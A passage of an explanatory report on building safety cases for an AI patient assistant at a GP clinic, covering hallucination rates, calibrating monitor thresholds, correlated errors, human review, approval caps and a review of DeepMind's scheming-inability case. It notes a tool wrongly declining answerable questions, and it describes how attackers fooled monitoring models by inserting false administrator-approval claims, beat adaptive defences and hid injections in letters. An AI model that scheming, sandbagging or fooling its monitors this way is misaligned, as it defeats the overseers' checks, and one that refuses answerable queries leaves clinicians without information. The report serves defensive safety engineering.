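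High error rates for small models need to be read with the same care. *CuraView* (2026) reports 45 suspected hallucinations (statements that the record doesn't support) in 154 sentences by Meditron-7B, a rate of 29 per cent. A language model flagged them, and no doctor checked the results. *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models* reports error rates of 23 to 25 per cent for four models that summarised reports on stroke treatment. The most common error was naming the wrong side of the body for a blood vessel, which is a mistake under any definition.

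In other cases, the result depends on what reviewers count as an error. In *Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls for Interhospital Transfer of Patients*, reviewers labelled some reasonable inferences as hallucinations because nobody had said them on the call. They also found a more dangerous error, in which the model reported a medicine as given when a doctor had only considered it. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026) puts published hallucination rates for clinical notes at 15 to 35 per cent and argues that strict definitions inflate them by treating medical inference as fabrication.

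Primary care is the most relevant setting for the clinic. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, clinicians rated summaries of simulated primary care records and noted 11 errors in those written by AI. They called only one a hallucination. That summary gave worsening diabetes as the reason a doctor had increased a patient's metformin, when the actual reason was that she had tolerated the first dose. The clinicians rated the AI summary higher overall in 25 of 70 cases.

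The search method also affects the count. *OmitEHR* (2026) describes a tool that lists possible omissions for reviewers to check. With its help, two clinicians agreed on at least one meaningful omission in 24 of 25 summaries written by a model. When a language model made the list instead, they agreed on at least one in only 12 of the same 25 summaries.

The clinic can't use any of these rates as an estimate for H4 in its safety case. It has to define an error before the test, for instance as a wrong medicine, dose, time or instruction that could change what the patient does, and then count such errors in its own assistant's replies. In 1,000 replies about medicines, Model S misstates a dose in 12 and Model L in 1. At 400 conversations a month that use the prescription record, with one such reply in each, Model S would misstate about five doses a month and Model L about five a year.

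### The MHRA's Airlock workshop

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical devices in Britain. Its AI Airlock programme brings companies and regulators together to examine real products. In February 2025 the MHRA held a workshop on hallucinations. Its report, *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshops*, came out in October 2025 and states that it is not formal policy.

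The test case was SmartGuideline, a tool that answers clinicians' questions from official British guidance and declines when it finds no relevant source. Reviewers checked every answer by hand and counted a hallucination as major if it could have affected a clinical decision. SmartGuideline produced no major hallucinations in 333 tests, while GPT-4o without the guidance produced 6 in 80 (7.5 per cent). However, in 35 tests (10.5 per cent) SmartGuideline wrongly responded that it lacked the information to answer, which GPT-4o never did. Its developer has since worked to reduce these omissions.

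Under the formula for tests without failure, 333 answers without a major hallucination support a true rate below 0.9 per cent, provided that the questions were independent and typical of real use. The comparison with GPT-4o is less precise, because 6 errors in 80 are compatible with a true rate from about 3 to 16 per cent.

Participants concluded that an omission can do as much harm as a false statement, especially if the clinician doesn't know that anything is missing. They wanted manufacturers to disclose the rates of both. They also recommended setting acceptable hallucination rates before approval, then monitoring those rates and controlling model versions afterwards. The clinic should therefore set limits for both kinds of error. Otherwise, an assistant that answers almost nothing could meet the limit for false statements.

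Some participants proposed three levels of risk. At the highest level, where errors could be severe, language models should not work without human oversight. At the middle level, they could summarise clinical records under supervision. At the lowest, they could handle administration and patient engagement with little risk. The clinic's assistant doesn't fit into one level. Booking an appointment is administration, but a message requesting one may also describe a heart attack, so the clinic has to assess each function separately.

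### When a model misses its limit

Model S does not meet the limit for emergencies. The clinic can narrow the product's use, redesign the product or choose another model, and it has to test again after any of these changes.

The clinic could restrict the assistant to appointments and repeat prescriptions and tell patients to phone about symptoms. Suppose this reduces the emergencies in its messages from 100 a month to 20. At a miss rate of 3 per cent, Model S would miss about seven a year, which is fewer than twelve. But patients who still mention a symptom will often do so in passing. If Model S misses 10 per cent of those messages, it will miss 24 a year. The clinic should state its limit both as a rate and as a yearly number, because narrowing the use can lower the number while raising the rate.

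A redesign could put a fixed question above the message box, asking whether the patient has any of several listed symptoms now. If she taps "yes", ordinary software sends her the emergency number and alerts the nurse. Model S could miss up to 50 emergencies a year, so the question would have to catch about three quarters of them to reduce the number missed to twelve. The clinic can't assume it will catch that many, because patients who don't recognise their own emergency will tap "no". To catch wrong doses, staff could approve replies in conversations that use the prescription record, which would take about 13 hours a month. A second model could also check the messages, but it would make its own errors.

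Model L narrowly meets the limit for emergencies and makes far fewer errors about doses. If the clinic chooses Model L, it has to accept the undisclosed parts of the model's configuration as assumptions. It also has to repeat the attack tests, since a model that is better at its task may still be easier to hijack.

If the clinic raises the limit to 4 per cent after seeing the results, the safety case should record the original limit, the reason for the change and who approved it. If there is no good reason to raise the limit and none of the other options works, the clinic should not release the assistant with Model S.

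## Adding model-based checks and human review

Before giving up on Model S, the clinic could have a second model read every message and alert the nurse to emergencies that Model S missed. This is a model-based check, in which a classifier or second language model judges inputs, outputs or actions. Both model-based checks and staff who review the assistant's work can be wrong. The safety case can credit either only for the first model's errors that it catches, which may be far fewer than its overall accuracy suggests. The clinic's figures in this section are again illustrative.

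### Missed violations and wrongly blocked actions

Most checks give each item a score, and ordinary software blocks or escalates whatever scores at or above a threshold. A lower threshold catches more violations but also stops more legitimate actions. Ray applies the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result in statistics, to this trade-off. For any miss rate the owner will tolerate, there is a minimum rate of wrongly blocked actions that no rule or combination of rules using the same information can beat. More information, such as the patient's earlier messages, may lower that minimum.

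A requirement for a check needs to limit both kinds of error, for example to at most 5 per cent of violations missed and at most 10 per cent of legitimate actions blocked. Many publications give only the AUC, which is the chance that a check scores a random violation above a random legitimate action. Two checks with the same AUC can have very different error rates at the threshold the owner needs.

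In Ray's main test, 23 models scored 132 short instructions, 97 legitimate and 35 that were attackers' goals. Their AUCs ranged from 0.66 to 0.86, where 0.5 is no better than guessing, and larger models were not consistently better. Llama Guard 3, a model trained as a safety filter, caught 85 per cent of the violations in a small set that Ray wrote, but only 54 per cent of the attackers' goals in the main test. It wrongly blocked about a tenth of the legitimate items in both tests. A filter's results on one kind of violation are weak evidence of how well it catches another, so the clinic can't assume that a general safety filter recognises heart attacks.

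A model used as a check also needs a minimum level of capability. Ray built 123 pairs of tool calls that were identical except that the instruction came from the trusted user in one and from untrusted data in the other. A 0.5-billion-parameter model never distinguished the two. A 3-billion-parameter model rated the unauthorised call as riskier in 15 pairs and scored the rest equally, while a 7-billion-parameter model got 116 right. If the clinic used a very small model to check Model S, it might get no protection.

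False alarms also add to the nurse's work. If the second check wrongly flags 3 per cent of the 9,900 ordinary messages a month, the nurse could receive as many as 297 messages on top of the 670 that the word list already sends.

### What a calibrated threshold guarantees

The owner can set the threshold from examples by a method called conformal calibration. For the clinic, it works as follows:

1. Collect *n* real emergencies and have the check score each one.
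2. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and choose a target miss rate δ.
3. Multiply (*n* + 1) by δ and round down. The score at that position in the list becomes the threshold.
4. If the position is zero, flag every message.

With 99 emergencies and a target of 1 per cent, the position is 100 × 0.01 = 1, so the lowest of the 99 scores becomes the threshold. If the next emergency comes from the same source as the others, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 1 in 100 chance of scoring below all the others and being missed.

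With 98 emergencies, the position rounds down to zero and the nurse receives all 10,000 messages, which meets the target but makes the check useless. The same thing happened to all 23 of Ray's models at a target of 5 per cent, because calibration could use only half of the 35 violations, which was too few. At a target of 10 per cent, Gemma-2-9B missed 1 per cent of violations but blocked 78 per cent of legitimate items.

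The guarantee holds on average over many repetitions of the whole procedure, including the collection of examples. For one particular set of 99 emergencies, the true miss rate has a 37 per cent chance (0.99⁹⁹) of being above 1 per cent and a 14 per cent chance of being above 2 per cent. A test on 299 cases without a miss supports a stronger claim, so the clinic should calibrate the check on one set of emergencies and test it on another.

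A task with several steps needs a stricter target for each step. If an agent has ten chances to do harm in a conversation, a 1 per cent limit for the conversation means a limit of 0.1 per cent per step, and the method then needs at least 999 examples. Calibrating on whole conversations avoids the stricter target, but those conversations have to resemble the ones that patients will have.

### When the cases change

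An attacker can choose cases unlike those used for calibration. Ray edited the text of all 35 attackers' goals to add a short claim that an administrator had already approved the action, and left the threshold at 0.5. The miss rate rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of 11 models. Gemma-2-9B's rose from 23 to 80 per cent. The rate fell for two Claude models, though chance could explain the change.

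In principle, an owner could add a margin for attacks by calibrating to a stricter target. But the margin has to cover the worst attack, and testing some attacks shows only that the worst is at least as bad as those. This matters if the clinic has a second model check the doses in replies and lets it read the attached letter, because an attacker could write in the letter that a pharmacist has approved the dose.

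Model-based checks can still do well against fixed attacks. When Aljumaily and colleagues tried text marking and attack detection without an enforcement layer, attack success fell from 66 to 10 per cent for the smaller Qwen model and from 86 per cent to zero for the larger. But they cite work in which attackers who adapted got past 12 published defences, most of them more than 90 per cent of the time, although attack success against most had been reported as near zero. The safety case can credit such a check with reducing ordinary errors and crude attacks, but shouldn't rely on it to stop an attacker who keeps trying.

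The cases can also change without an attacker, because blocking an action affects what the agent or the user does next. Ray ran an agent through 949 attacked tasks with and without a check on each tool call. A strict check reduced successful attacks from 45 to 4, but it blocked 78 per cent of all calls, and task success fell from 25 to 18 per cent. A more lenient check blocked 12 per cent of calls and reduced successful attacks to 30, a drop that could be due to chance.

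In a separate run of 389 tasks, the lenient check prevented 29 attacks that had succeeded without it, but 22 others succeeded only when it was present. After a refusal, the agent sometimes took a different route that led to an attack. Some of the 22 may reflect ordinary variation, since repeated runs gave slightly different counts. Either way, logs from an assistant without a check can't show how it will behave with one. A patient whose message is held might rephrase it or give up, so the clinic has to test the finished product with the check on.

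### Errors that coincide

Suppose that Model L does much worse with real patients than in the clinic's test and misses 5 of the 100 emergencies in a month. A second check misses 20 per cent of emergencies overall. If its errors are independent of the model's, it misses 20 per cent of those five, so one emergency a month gets past both. But as with the word list, the check may miss many of the same emergencies as the model. If it misses 60 per cent of the five, three get past both. Its overall miss rate would still be 20 per cent if it missed 17 of the other 95.

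The table shows the same calculation for Model S at its tested rate of three misses a month.

| Share of the model's misses that the check also misses | Missed by both, Model L at 5 a month | Missed by both, Model S at 3 a month |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 20% (independent errors) | 1 | 0.6 |
| 60% | 3 | 1.8 |
| 100% | 5 | 3 |

The clinic's limit of 1 per cent allows one missed emergency a month. Model S with the check would meet this limit if the errors were independent and fail it at 60 per cent, so the check's overall accuracy isn't enough to show whether the pair is acceptable. Without evidence about how the errors overlap, the clinic can assume only that the pair misses no more than the better of the two would alone. Ray gives this bound for any number of checks. The false alarms from two checks can be as many as the sum of those each would raise alone.

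To measure the overlap, the clinic can run the check on emergencies that the model is known to miss. It has 30 of these for Model S but only 4 for Model L. Even if the check caught all four, the clinic could claim only that it misses fewer than about 53 per cent of such messages. It is harder to establish what a second check adds to a better model because there are fewer missed emergencies to test it on. The clinic could instead test the model and the check together, which gives the combined miss rate directly.

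Studies of language models give good reason to expect their errors to overlap. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Two related Llama models agreed on 97 per cent of the questions they both got wrong in one large set of benchmark results. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 agreed on more than 99 per cent, although no public information links them. More accurate models tended to agree more in their errors, so the clinic might gain less than it hopes from using a second strong model to check Model L.

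That measure counts only questions that both models got wrong, so it doesn't show how often a check fails when the model does. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a more suitable measure, the share of answer pairs with at least one wrong answer in which both models give the same wrong answer. On the GPQA Diamond science questions, this share ranged from 0.021 to 0.465 over four pairs of models. In the clinic's example with Model L, independent errors would give a share of 1/24, or about 0.04, and the 60 per cent overlap would give 3/22, or about 0.14. The choice of pair matters, but scores on science questions don't show which pair would work best on patients' messages.

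A second model from another company may still make the same mistakes as the first. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), GPT-4.1 and three Claude models all answered 6 of 46 GPQA questions wrongly. When GPT-4.1 and a Claude model gave the same wrong answer, each tended to repeat it across attempts, so asking either model again would rarely have exposed the error. The sample was small, and the tendency to choose the same wrong answer was not statistically significant.

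Checks that work differently may miss fewer of the same emergencies. The clinic could train a small classifier on old messages that nurses have labelled. But if the nurses also overlooked an emergency described as "a weight on the ribs", the classifier would learn that the message was harmless.

### Checks on intent, surroundings and execution

Some proposals give each check a different job. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues argue in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (May 2026) that no single check can make an agent safe. They propose three layers and illustrate them with a care robot that has to visit three residents, bring water to those who need it and not disturb anyone who is resting.

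The first layer compares the robot's plan with the caregiver's intent and the home's rules, and rejects a plan that leaves out the water. The second checks the surroundings and blocks the visit to Room 15 because a clinical procedure is taking place there. The third controls the robot as it carries out the plan and stops it when a resident steps into the corridor. There are three layers because each needs information that doesn't exist at the previous stage.

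Bensalem and colleagues present a proof that at least three layers are needed. It starts by requiring a system to approve the intent before observing the surroundings, judge the surroundings only from observation, and judge the movement only while it happens. Three stages follow almost immediately from these requirements. They count a single component that carries out the checks in sequence as three layers with hidden boundaries, so it can't serve as a counterexample. The proof therefore supports a claim about the order of the checks more than a claim about the number of components.

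The requirements suit a robot better than the clinic assistant. Whether a patient may request 56 tablets depends on the prescription record, so the clinic must check its current records before approving the request. Checking does no harm, because nothing irreversible happens until the request goes out. The third requirement hardly applies, since a booking is a single change to the diary and doesn't need continuous control as a robot's movement does. One enforcement layer can compare the patient's tap with the records at the moment of the call.

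The arithmetic is useful for any product with several safeguards that must all work. If each of three layers holds with probability 0.99, each fails 1 per cent of the time. At worst the failures never coincide, so at least one layer fails 3 per cent of the time, and all three hold with probability of at least

0.99 + 0.99 + 0.99 − 2 = 0.97

This bound doesn't require independence, but the three figures must be true for the same population of cases. Bensalem and colleagues concede that estimating them for language-model agents is an open problem. In their example, layers with probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92 give a lower bound of 0.77. If the second layer's probability falls to 0.75, the bound drops to 0.62, and raising the other two to 0.99 brings it back only to 0.73.

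They offer a second formula as a tighter lower bound. It adds the chance that each pair of layers fails together but leaves out the correction for all three failing at once. This makes it an upper bound, so a safety case shouldn't use it. In their example, it gives 0.830, while the exact value from the same inputs is 0.826.

These three layers have different jobs, so a failure in any one of them is enough to cause harm. With two checks for emergencies, both have to fail before harm occurs. If the failure rates stay the same, errors that coincide make the three-layer system safer, because the failures fall on fewer cases, but they make the pair of emergency checks less safe. A writer who applies the formula for one arrangement to the other can get the effect of a shared model backwards.

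### People as a check

A person usually reviews what a check flags, and the safety case has to include that person's failure rate too. Suppose the nurse overlooks 2 per cent of the emergencies in her queue. Nearly all of the 100 monthly emergencies reach her, so she overlooks about two a month, while Model L at its tested rate misses 0.4. An emergency she overlooks does less harm than one the model misses, because the patient has already received the emergency number. Still, with a strong model, the clinic may gain more by shortening the queue than by improving the model. The nurse also can't catch an emergency that neither the word list nor the model sends her.

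Review can remove many errors. *For the record*, a review of speech technology in clinical documentation, cites a study in which human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6 to 7.8 per cent. It warns that omissions may be especially hard to find because the reader has to notice what is missing. In one simulation, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft note, more than twice the two minutes the clinic allowed for a reply.

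Results from 2025 and 2026 experiments differ on how well people catch a model's mistakes, and much of the difference may come from what the reviewer sees. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people checked factual claims on which the model's confidence was low. Seeing only the evidence the model had found raised their accuracy from 71.3 to 79.3 per cent on claims the model had judged correctly, but made no clear difference on claims it had got wrong (64.0 per cent, compared with 61.5 per cent without help). Forms of help that led people to over-rely on the model gave no overall gain, because they were the most useful when it was right and the most harmful when it was wrong.

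*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found a similar pattern on 122 items chosen because the model had low confidence, 76 of which it got wrong. Showing people the model's two most likely answers clearly helped when the model was right but gave no meaningful gain when it was wrong. People who saw the model's answers adopted wrong ones more often than not. This asymmetry did not appear when people answered smaller parts of the question without seeing the model's answers.

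Two other studies are more encouraging. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people who reviewed court cases with an AI assistant caught most of its wrong recommendations, and they gained more from its correct advice than they lost from the errors they accepted. The question-answering teams in *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) switched from a correct answer to an AI's wrong one only 1.7 per cent of the time. But when one AI agreed with a team's wrong answer, the team failed to adopt correct advice 64.5 per cent of the time. If Model L and a second check both label a message as routine, a nurse who sees both labels may be harder to alert than one who sees neither.

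Fluent output may make review harder. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites studies in which users took a fluent style or citations as a sign of accuracy. Experienced programmers similarly assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. A wrong dose from Model L is likely to come in a well-written reply, so a reviewer can't rely on clumsy wording to alert her to it.

None of these experiments directly tested whether the same people catch a smaller share of errors when the system becomes more accurate. This is plausible, since a reviewer who rarely finds an error has less reason to look closely, but the clinic should measure the risk rather than assume a rate.

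The effect could be large enough to change how useful review is. In 400 replies about medicines a month, Model S misstates about five doses and Model L misstates 0.4. A reviewer who catches 90 per cent of Model S's wrong doses leaves about 0.5 a month, slightly more than Model L produces with no review at all. If she catches only half of Model L's wrong doses, 0.2 a month remain. Model L with a less attentive reviewer is still safer in this example, but the same 13 hours of work prevent about 0.2 errors a month instead of 4.5.

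The clinic can measure a reviewer's miss rate by planting replies with known errors in her queue. The software should never send these replies. If she catches all 30 of 30 planted errors, the result supports a miss rate below about 10 per cent. The errors should include omissions and well-written mistakes. Planting them may make her more alert than usual, so the clinic should either keep doing it after the test or treat the result as optimistic. Her screen should show the relevant prescription entry beside the reply, but no verdict from a model.

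### Approval requests and a cap on them

Attackers can exploit a reviewer's occasional mistakes by submitting many bad requests. If she has a 90 per cent chance of catching each one, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of 25 gets through is 93 per cent.

Aljumaily and colleagues simulated this problem using assumed figures rather than measurements of people. Their simulated reviewer catches 90 per cent of bad requests when fresh. Her catch rate falls as legitimate requests tire her, and each earlier bad attempt or request lowers it by a further 7 per cent of its value, so ten of these cut it by more than half.

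With review but no enforcement layer, a model that always obeys the attacker carried out a severe action, such as changing an industrial setting, in every episode. Removing both reviewer fatigue and the effect of repeated requests reduced this to 92.6 per cent of episodes.

Asking for approval of severe actions made no difference when the strictest enforcement layer was in place, because that layer had already blocked the unauthorised ones. Review helped when it also covered less severe, permitted actions taken after the agent had read untrusted text. This reduced the attack success rate from 23.1 to 8.7 per cent, with 0.57 approval requests per legitimate task.

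The simulation then capped the number of approval requests per episode, and software refused any beyond the cap. The table shows the results for the fully compromised model, with harm on the same 0-to-10 scale as before. The benign completion figures come from episodes without an attack.

| Cap on requests | Severe actions, review alone | Harm, review alone | Benign completion, review alone | Harm, review behind the strictest layer |
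|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.3% | 2.25 | 95.4% | 0.04 |
| 2 | 37.4% | 4.40 | 99.4% | 0.22 |
| 4 | 73.2% | 7.59 | 99.5% | 0.24 |
| 8 | 97.8% | 9.80 | 99.5% | 0.24 |
| None | 100% | 10.00 | 99.5% | 0.24 |

A cap of one request prevents most severe actions even without an enforcement layer, but a rate of 17.3 per cent is still far too high for a system that can change industrial settings. With the layer in place, the same cap reduces the harm from 0.24 to 0.04 and lowers benign completion by only half a percentage point. The exact figures depend on the invented reviewer, but limiting an attacker's attempts helps with any reviewer as long as each attempt has some chance of success.

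If the clinic decides to have staff approve replies about medicines, it can cap approval requests at one per conversation. If there is another request, ordinary software leaves the reply unsent, sends a fixed message and passes the conversation to reception. The cap is an enforced property, because the software only has to count requests. It must not apply to emergency alerts, because refusing an extra alert could leave a patient with chest pain waiting.

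## Writing and reviewing the argument for a given model

The clinic now has a policy for the enforcement layer, test results for both models and an estimate of how many errors its reviewers miss. A safety case has to combine these into one argument. The kind of argument that works for a hazard depends on what protects against it, and partly on how capable the model is.

### "It cannot", "the product prevents it" and "it reliably does not"

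The usual categories come from Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*. They were concerned with catastrophes that cost thousands of lives or billions of dollars, but three of their categories also apply to an ordinary product:

- Inability: the model cannot cause the harm in any realistic setting.
- Control: the model might cause the harm if nothing stopped it, but the measures around it do.
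- Trustworthiness: the model could cause the harm, but it reliably behaves as intended.

A fourth kind of argument is deference, in which people rely on the judgement of AI advisers they have found credible. Clymer and colleagues expect developers to move from inability arguments towards deference as models become more powerful.

To make an inability argument, testers first list the ways a model could cause the harm. They then design tasks the model would have to master before it could do so, train it on those tasks and show that it still fails. A control argument has the same form, but the testers have to show that neither the model nor its users can get round the restrictions. This argument also depends on capability, because a stronger model may get round restrictions that were enough for a weaker one.

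For a trustworthiness argument, testers try the model in many circumstances and argue that its good behaviour will continue in use. Clymer and colleagues describe two ways this argument can fail. Real use may differ from the test, for example because thousands of users put more effort into finding jailbreaks than the testers did. Some harmful inputs may also be too rare to appear in a test but still turn up in use.

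At the clinic, a more capable model is more dangerous for only some hazards, but the expected move from one category of argument to the next is based on the assumption that greater capability brings greater danger. Model S needs no skill to put the wrong number in a cancellation, so an inability argument can't cover H1. The harm in H3 comes from a lack of ability, and a trustworthiness argument becomes easier to support as the model improves.

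| Argument | Example at the clinic | With Model S | With Model L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inability | The model cannot find a flaw in the enforcement layer | Weak, because an attacker could find the flaw with a stronger model and hide the attack in a letter | Not available |
| Control | The layer refuses a second request for 56 tablets | Holds if the model is isolated | Holds if the model is isolated, which takes stronger evidence |
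| Trustworthiness | The model misses fewer than 1 per cent of emergencies | Fails | Holds narrowly |

Lee and colleagues similarly distinguish control-based claims, which depend on something outside the model, from intrinsic claims, which depend on the model's own properties. The claim that a model refuses a request because of its training is intrinsic, while the claim that a filter around the model refuses it is control-based. This classification shows where the protection is, but not how reliable it is. A filter that is itself a language model can be wrong, so the clinic would still have to treat the filter's refusals as a measured property.

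The clinic needs two more of their claim types. A constrained claim holds only within stated limits, such as text messages from the clinic's own patients. A marginal claim is relative to something else, such as the previous version of a system. The clinic makes a marginal claim when it defends its limit for missed emergencies by noting that receptionists miss 2 per cent. In their review, Lee and colleagues found that such comparisons often lacked a numerical threshold or omitted how well the baseline system had been assured. The clinic should therefore record how it counted the receptionists' misses.

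### Setting out the claims

Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, uses an insulin pump to show how to begin an argument. The top claim is that the pump is adequately safe for routine use. Before supporting this claim, he defines each term. A design document identifies the pump, the treatment guidelines define routine use, and "adequately safe" means that the risk from every hazard is as low as reasonably practicable. He then writes one claim for each of the pump's three hazards, which are low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection.

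Hawkins separates two kinds of argument. A risk argument contains only claims about the system that bear directly on how a hazard could arise. A confidence argument gives reasons to believe some part of the risk argument. When writers mix them, the combined argument is often so long that readers lose track of how the system reduces risk. At the clinic, "the layer refuses a second request" belongs in the risk argument, and "the person who reviewed the layer's code did not write it" belongs in the confidence argument.

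For the clinic, "acceptably safe" means that the assistant meets a limit for each hazard. The clinic set these limits before testing, and they are illustrative, like all its figures:

- H1 and H2: no action that the policy forbids.
- H3: at most 1 per cent of emergencies missed, or twelve a year.
- H4: at most twelve wrong doses a year reaching patients. For other false statements, such as a wrong appointment time, the clinic relies on the diary panel under each reply.

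### A first draft for Model S

*Top claim: with Model S in its recorded configuration, the assistant is acceptably safe for appointments, repeat prescriptions and questions that don't involve symptoms.*

1. (H1, H2) Whatever the model writes, the layer allows no action that breaks the clinic's nine rules. Evidence: a code review, tests with each rule deleted in turn, and hostile calls sent straight to the layer.
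2. (H1, H2) Nothing on the model's server can reach the diary or the prescription system except through the layer. Evidence: failed connection attempts from that server with administrator rights, and the nightly comparison of logs.
3. (H3) Model S doesn't reply to a message that the patient has marked as mentioning a symptom, or that contains a listed symptom word. Software sends the emergency number and puts the message in the nurse's queue. Evidence: a code review and tests of both routes.
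4. (H3) Of all emergencies, fewer than 1 per cent get past the patient's answer, the word list and the model. Evidence: none yet.
5. (H4) Staff approve every reply in conversations where the model has opened the prescription record, and no more than twelve wrong doses a year reach patients. Evidence: 12 wrong doses in 1,000 test replies, and a reviewer who caught 30 of 30 planted errors.

Claim 3 follows from the test in which Model S mishandled 30 of 1,000 emergencies. The clinic can't let this model judge how urgent a symptom is, so software asks each patient whether their message mentions a symptom or feeling unwell. If the patient answers yes, a nurse reads the message. Patients can answer this question without recognising an emergency. Someone with "a weight on the ribs" may answer yes even if she thinks she has pulled a muscle.

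Other patients will mention a symptom in passing and answer no, so the argument needs claim 4. To support it, the clinic could run a trial in which a nurse reads every message until 299 emergencies have arrived, which would take about three months and 167 hours of reading. If no emergency got past the question, the list and the model, the result would support the limit. Until then, the clinic can claim only that the assistant is acceptably safe while a nurse reads everything.

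The wider question also increases the nurse's queue, perhaps from 22 messages a day to 50. She might overlook emergencies as a result, so the hazard log needs an entry for that risk.

Claim 5 relies heavily on the reviewer. Twelve wrong doses in 1,000 replies are compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.9 per cent, or 93 wrong doses in the 4,800 replies the clinic sends about medicines each year. The test with planted errors supports a reviewer miss rate below about 10 per cent, so the reviewer would miss at most about nine of those wrong doses a year. Each bound has 95 per cent confidence, so the clinic can have at least 90 per cent confidence that both hold.

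### A first draft for Model L

*Top claim: with Model L in its recorded configuration, the assistant is acceptably safe for appointments, repeat prescriptions and general questions, including messages that mention symptoms.*

1. (H1, H2) The same claim as for Model S, with the same evidence.
2. (H1, H2) The supplier's service has no access to any clinic system and runs no tools on the clinic's behalf, and its text goes only to the layer and the patient's screen. Evidence: the service's settings, the contract, failed connection attempts from the clinic's program that calls the supplier, and hostile calls that testers devised with the strongest model they could lawfully obtain.
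3. (H3) Model L misses fewer than 1 per cent of emergencies. Evidence: 4 misses in 1,000 test messages, which puts the rate below about 0.9 per cent with 95 per cent confidence.
4. (H3) The test messages are independent of each other and typical of patients' emergencies. Evidence: a record of where they came from, and two clinicians' independent marking.
5. (H4) The same claim as for Model S. Evidence: 1 wrong dose in 1,000 test replies, and the same reviewer's test.

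The first claim is the same for both models because it holds for any text that reaches the layer. The second needs more support for Model L, because Model S's failure to break in is poor evidence that a more capable model would fail, and the clinic can't inspect the supplier's machines.

Under Claim 3, Model L, unlike Model S, may reply to a patient who mentions a symptom, since the clinic has measured how often Model L fails to escalate an emergency. The margin is small because, at the upper bound, the model would miss 11 emergencies a year, and the limit is 12.

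Model L's replies still need review for H4. One wrong dose in 1,000 replies is compatible with up to about 23 a year, so the reviewer has to catch roughly half of them to meet the limit. That is a much easier standard than the one for Model S, but Model L's errors may be harder to notice. The clinic should test the reviewer with planted errors written in Model L's style before relying on the review.

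### Whether a model's good behaviour should count

In claim 3, the clinic relies on Model L behaving well. Some safety engineers object to this when a failure would be severe. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues argue in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) that behavioural tests alone can't support a high-stakes decision about a model whose workings nobody can inspect. They point out that very low failure rates are difficult to demonstrate by testing, and that results for one version don't guarantee how the next will behave.

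The strictest response is to write a case that doesn't rely on the model's behaviour at all. Such a case still holds if the model is replaced, as the clinic's first claim does. The owner doesn't have to wonder whether the supplier has changed the model or argue about how realistic a test was. For H3, the clinic could do this by having a nurse read all 10,000 messages a month, which would take about 56 hours at 20 seconds each.

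The argument for giving credit starts from harms that depend on meaning, such as a missed heart attack, where software has no record to check against. Habli and colleagues note a similar difficulty with image classifiers, which usually have no correct answer to compare their output with while they are running. One of their examples is a satellite that detects wildfires. It must identify 95 per cent of active fires in the images it takses and raise no more false alarms than the existing service's average of 52 a month, among other safety requirements. The satellite's safety case depends on these measured properties. Applying the same reasoning to patients' messages is an inference, but the problem has the same form.

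A safety case that gives the model no credit also relies on behaviour. If a nurse reads every message, the case depends on her measured failure rate instead of the model's. The case would still hold if the model changed, but at the rates assumed earlier, she would overlook more emergencies than Model L misses.

Three kinds of evidence would help decide between these positions. The first is a count of incidents and near misses that a rule could have blocked. If rules could have blocked nearly all of them, a safety case loses little by ignoring the model's behaviour. The read-only test of LeanGuard gives some reason to doubt that they could, since hundreds of attacks succeeded without changing a record.

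Another question is whether test results predict what happens in use. If a product went through several models and its real miss rate stayed within the bound from testing each time, the case for giving credit would be much stronger. If the rate repeatedly exceeded that bound, the stricter view would gain support. Such evidence is scarce. Lee and colleagues found that no more than about a tenth of their studies linked claims to monitoring and governance after release.

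The required failure rate also matters. Barrett and colleagues had in mind harms such as 100 deaths or a billion dollars of damage from one incident, for which people demand extremely low failure rates. A missed heart attack can kill one patient, but the person who would otherwise do the job at the clinic also misses some. Testing can show whether the product meets a limit of 1 per cent, but it could not do so for a limit of one in 12,000.

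The clinic therefore gives neither model credit for H1 and H2, which rules can handle. It gives Model L credit for H3, with a named configuration and a bound. It keeps the two branches separate, so changing the model invalidates the test results for H3 but not the argument about the layer's rules.

### What reviewers found missing at Google DeepMind

Barrett and colleagues reviewed a safety case in which Google DeepMind argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims that its developers did not intend. DeepMind reasoned that a model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation to cause such harm. DeepMind's tests indicated that Gemini lacked these abilities.

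Six reviewers spent about a day a week on it for three months. They praised the clear structure and DeepMind's decision to publish its tests, and thought the case more explicit than most public justifications for releasing a frontier model. They also found much missing:

- the decision that the case was meant to support
- a definition of "severe harm"
- a description of the system, including whether it covered tools, memory and guardrails as well as the model
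- the meaning of "internal deployment", which could be a few teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees
- a structured hazard log, numerical risk targets and an estimate of the remaining risk
- measures to detect a model that performed badly on purpose
- measurable conditions under which the case would cease to hold

The reviewers saw only published documents, so some of the missing items may exist inside the company. They also couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on a release or had written it as research, and they judged it by the standard for a release. Bloomfield helped to devise the review method, so the team's favourable opinion of the method isn't independent. But other readers can easily check most of the gaps by looking for the missing items in the published case.

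The clinic can't spend four person-months on a review. It may not need to, because many of the faults were already evident when the six reviewers first read the case separately and noted their doubts. The clinic could ask a clinical safety officer from another practice and a security engineer to each spend a day doing the same, before they talk to each other or to the writer.

### A procedure for the reviewer

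A reviewer of the clinic's drafts can work through them in five steps:

1. List the ways the product could cause harm before reading the clinic's hazard log, then compare the two lists.
2. Find every claim that depends on the model but doesn't name its configuration.
3. Trace each test result to the configuration, instructions and cases that produced it.
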